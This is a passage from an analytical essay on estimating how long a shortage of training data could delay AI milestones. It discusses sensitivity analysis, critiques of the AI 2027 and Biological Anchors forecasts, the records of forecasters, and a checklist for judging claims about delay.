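Research on *N* would therefore reduce the uncertainty most. An experiment that narrowed the range of *N* from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100 would reduce the variance by 2.45, while learning both *s* and *Y* exactly would reduce it by only 1.56. Training copies of a model on different numbers of project records, as proposed earlier, would be such an experiment. Most public evidence, such as what companies pay contractors and how many they hire, is about *Y* instead.

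For a more complicated simulation, the estimator can sort the draws by one input, divide them into perhaps 20 equal groups, and average the logarithm of the collection time in each group. The variance of those averages divided by the total variance is approximately that input's share of the variance. If many draws have no delay, the logarithm is undefined for those draws, and it is better to measure how each input changes the chance of a delay longer than a year.

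The shares add up this neatly only when the inputs are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between ln *N* and ln *s*, the total variance is 3.80. Learning *N* would reduce it to 1.29, but learning *s* would hardly reduce it, because *N* tends to be high when *s* is high and the two effects almost exactly cancel.

An input's share also depends on the range the estimator gave it. A range that is too narrow makes the input look unimportant, and anything the formula holds fixed gets a share of zero. The basic formula assumes that people collect records at a constant rate and that the number they need never falls, so a sensitivity analysis can't show how much those assumptions matter.

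### Changing the formula

Testing such assumptions requires changing the formula and rerunning the model with the same inputs. In the second row of the table, the speed of collection doubles every two years. In the third, the speed doubles and the number of records needed halves every two years. The last row uses the basic formula, but the milestone requires records of three kinds of project, each with its own independent draw, so the slowest collection sets the date.

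| Formula | Median | 95th percentile | Over 1 year | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7 months | 34 years | 42% | 13% |
| Collection speeds up | 7 months | 7 years | 39% | 2% |
| Collection speeds up and the need falls | 6 months | 4 years | 34% | under 0.1% |
| Three collections, all required | 4.5 years | 108 years | 80% | 33% |

The third row is somewhat too optimistic, because *s* already allows for some improvement in algorithms. Even so, the chance of waiting more than ten years varies from almost nothing to one in three across the rows, with the same input ranges in each. A claim that data will delay AI by decades usually depends on the assumption that neither collection nor learning gets much faster, and anyone who makes it should defend that assumption directly.

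### What a critic found in the AI 2027 model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. The model's forecasters replied about six months later in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They rejected most of the criticisms but accepted several, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

The most important dispute was about the shape of a curve. In one version of the model, the time horizon took 4.5 months to double and each later doubling took 10% less time. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

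4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. titotal took this as a sign that the formula was wrong. The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Their answer explains the odd behaviour but doesn't show that the curve has the right shape.

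They still expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, and now think their original 45% weight on this was too low. One of their reasons is that long tasks depend heavily on planning and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. Going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two. titotal doubted this for language models, which have far more tutorials and examples to learn from for short tasks than for long ones. This is much like the disagreement over workflow records. A forecaster who uses a baseline with an accelerating horizon has already assumed that a lack of long examples won't matter much, and adding a long data delay conflicts with that assumption.

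METR's measurements don't determine which curve to use for forecasting. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters, and both fit almost equally well. One curve gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a time horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data.

titotal also compared the write-up with the code. The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. They replied that the write-up did give those dates, but admitted that it could have been clearer. They also agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and dropped it from their next model. A graph on the AI 2027 website did not come from the model at all, which they conceded was a mistake, and they later found a bug in the graph's own code. They denied that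 the write-up had misrepresented the model.

Some of the numbers had little support. The first version gave no range for the 10% reduction, although the reduction strongly affected the date. One argument for the reduction actually counted against it, because companies had begun to release models sooner after finishing them, which makes progress look faster than it is. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. He and his colleagues still defend using judgement where data is lacking, because they think a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

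The most useful check was to run the model backwards. It implied that AI had made research in earlier years slower than it would have been without AI. This absurd result came from the missing subtraction described earlier, and the forecasters hadn't run the test before publishing. Fixing the error, along with corrections from a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Outside criticism thus moved the date by more than two years, as long as many estimates of the delay from a data shortage.

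We can run the same backward test on a data model, though the test is easier to pass. Suppose someone had used the worked example in early 2025 to estimate how long developers would need to collect records of one-day tasks. A person can record about 125 of these in the time it takes to record one six-month project, so with the median inputs, collection would take about two days. The model would have predicted no visible delay, and time horizons did grow past a working day without one. But this hardly supports the model's prediction for six-month projects, where the long recording time causes most of the delay. Horizons of several months would be a much better test.

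*The practical value of flawed models* accepts titotal's technical points but defends acting on such forecasts. People who ignore a flawed model still act on some belief about the future, often one they haven't examined. This is a good reason to use a rough estimate of data delay in planning, but not to trust its exact date.

### How one growth rate moved a forecast by decades

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast called Biological Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how quickly developers would get that much. Her central date was in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that is about 20 years later than current forecasts, even though most of her assumptions held up well.

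Most of the error came from one number. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's later figure is 3 times. With her other assumptions, effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch's figures. The time needed to cross a gap of 12 orders of magnitude at a constant growth rate *g* is

12 / log<sub>10</sub> *g* years.

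This gives 22 years for 3.6-fold growth and 12 years for 10.7-fold growth. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 8.3-fold growth and 13 years, so that correction accounts for nearly all of the difference. The real models are more complicated but respond the same way. Tom Davidson's 2023 model gave a median of 2043, which moved to 2030 when John Crox put in Epoch's figures.

Cotra based her estimate mainly on one study of programs that classify images. In that study, the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She assumed slower progress for general AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones. She said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

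Cotra examined which inputs mattered, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for treating algorithmic efficiency and other core variables as single values rather than distributions. If the model had sampled these variables from distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown how much the date depended on them.

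A reader commenting at Astral Codex Ten offered another explanation, that social pressure had largely settled the conclusion in advance. On this account, if Cotra had used a better figure for algorithms, she might have changed some other input to keep the date reasonable. The article's author replied that Cotra had little freedom, because hers was the only study of its kind at the time. The reader answered that her later update shortened the forecast through several other changes. Nobody can test either account now, but an estimator can guard against the problem by writing down every range before calculating the result. Lifland did something similar when he judged how hard successive doublings of the time horizon would be before he saw what his answers implied.

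In a data model, the equivalent number is how fast the need for records falls. If the need fell 1.3-fold a year, a collection that would otherwise take 34 years would take 6.4 years. At threefold a year, it would take 2.4 years. Nobody has measured this rate for long projects, so an estimator should at least give it a range.

### How forecasters of AI have done

Experts have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert on the institute's panel is probably underestimating progress substantially. The panel has since changed its view somewhat. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting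 records) expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

AI 2027 was wrong in the opposite direction. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario came out in April 2025 and put the superhuman coder 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of that pace, the superhuman coder would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. AI Futures Project also gives 2028 for its newer milestone, the Automated Coder.

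The 65% figure may be too harsh. AI Futures explains that the scenario overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR's study showing a slowdown had not yet appeared. Progress measured from the true starting point would look better. The forecasters were also grading their own work, although they had published the predictions in advance.

Another forecast from the same camp has a mixed record so far. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, two as still open and two as too early to grade. It rates one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

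These results don't measure how well anyone predicts delays caused by a data shortage. The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that can be checked automatically, and developers can already make practice material for such tasks. A panel that underestimates progress on them could still predict progress on office work correctly. AI 2027's slower pace isn't evidence of a data shortage either, since wrong assumptions about investment or the usefulness of AI could also explain it.

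Epoch AI delayed its projected date for running out of public text by about four years after researchers found better ways to use the text, and Cotra also underestimated what better methods could do. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to take improvements in learning seriously when estimating how many records a model will need.

If the experts' baseline is too late, moving it earlier makes a data delay more likely, other things being equal. But the faster progress might come from algorithms that also need fewer records, which could make a delay less likely. A forecaster who moves the baseline should therefore also reconsider *s*, rather than just subtract the same number of years from the delay.

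### Results that would change the estimate

An estimator should decide in advance which observations would change the model. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard, for example, lists the evidence that would reverse each of its grades. The table gives suggested tests for data delay, with a deadline of the end of 2027. The thresholds are judgements, and another estimator could reasonably choose different ones.

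| Observation | Shorten the estimate if | Lengthen the estimate if |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on expert data for each new occupation | The hours needed halve every year | The hours needed stay level or rise |
| Failures on unfamiliar long tasks as developers add environments | Ten times as many environments halve the failures | Ten times as many remove a quarter of the failures or less |
| Gains in fields left out of training | They are at least half as large as gains in trained fields | They are a tenth as large or less |
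| Research plans and test designs by AI, judged by experts who don't know who wrote them | Experts find them useful at least half as often as human work | Experts hardly ever find them useful |

The table omits total spending on expert data because, as explained earlier, it is a poor guide. If developers began to buy thousands of records of six-month projects, the estimator should consider it more likely that such records are needed, but also raise *Y* and assume that collection has started.

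Small differences in how much new environments help can greatly change how many are needed. Suppose a model fails 80% of unfamiliar long tasks after training in 100 environments, and the goal is 20%. If every tenfold increase in environments halves the failure rate, the developer needs 10,000 environments. At 50 a year per engineer, that is 200 engineer-years of work, or one year for 200 engineers. If every tenfold increase removes only a quarter of the failures, the developer needs about 6.6 million environments, or 130,000 engineer-years. A test with 1,000 environments could distinguish the two cases, because the failure rate would be 40% in the first and 60% in the second.

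Tests of transfer work best on open models, because outsiders can control the training data. If a closed model became much better at law after training on code, the reason might only be that the company had also bought legal data. Hu and colleagues found that typical transfer outside the trained fields was close to zero, so the starting point is low.

Progress on work that no program can check may be the most informative result for office jobs. METR's staff found none of the AI-written tests in its November 2026 update useful, so even a modest success rate would be a real change. In the earlier calculation of substitutes, raising the factor for uncheckable work roughly halved the number of human records needed.

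METR's time horizons can help to update *q*, the probability that there is no shortage. On the trend reported in November 2026, the horizon would reach a working month by mid-2027. Suppose an estimator starts with a *q* of 40% and thinks this has a 90% chance of happening by the end of 2027 without a shortage, but only a 30% chance with one. If it happens, the new value is

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 67%.

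The chance that collection takes more than a year falls from 25% to 14%, and the median becomes zero. Suppose instead that the horizon is still about a week at the end of 2027, and that the estimator had given this a 10% chance if there was no shortage and a 70% chance if there was one. *q* then falls to 9%, and the chance that collection takes more than a year rises to 38%. A lack of compute or a pause in training could also cause a stall, so the estimator should include those possibilities in the 10%.

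### A checklist for claims about delay

A reader who hears that data will delay AI by some number of years can ask the following questions.

1. Which milestone does the claim concern, and would two people agree on when AI had reached it?
2. What data is missing, and how long is each record?
3. Is the number a delay or only a collection time?
4. Is it a median, an average or a bad case, and how likely is no delay at all?
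5. Does the baseline date already include a data shortage?
6. Which input affects the result most, and what evidence supports its range?
7. What happens if collection gets faster or models learn from fewer records over time?
8. Does the code match the description, and does the model give sensible results for past years?
9. What observation, and by what date, would make the forecaster change the number?
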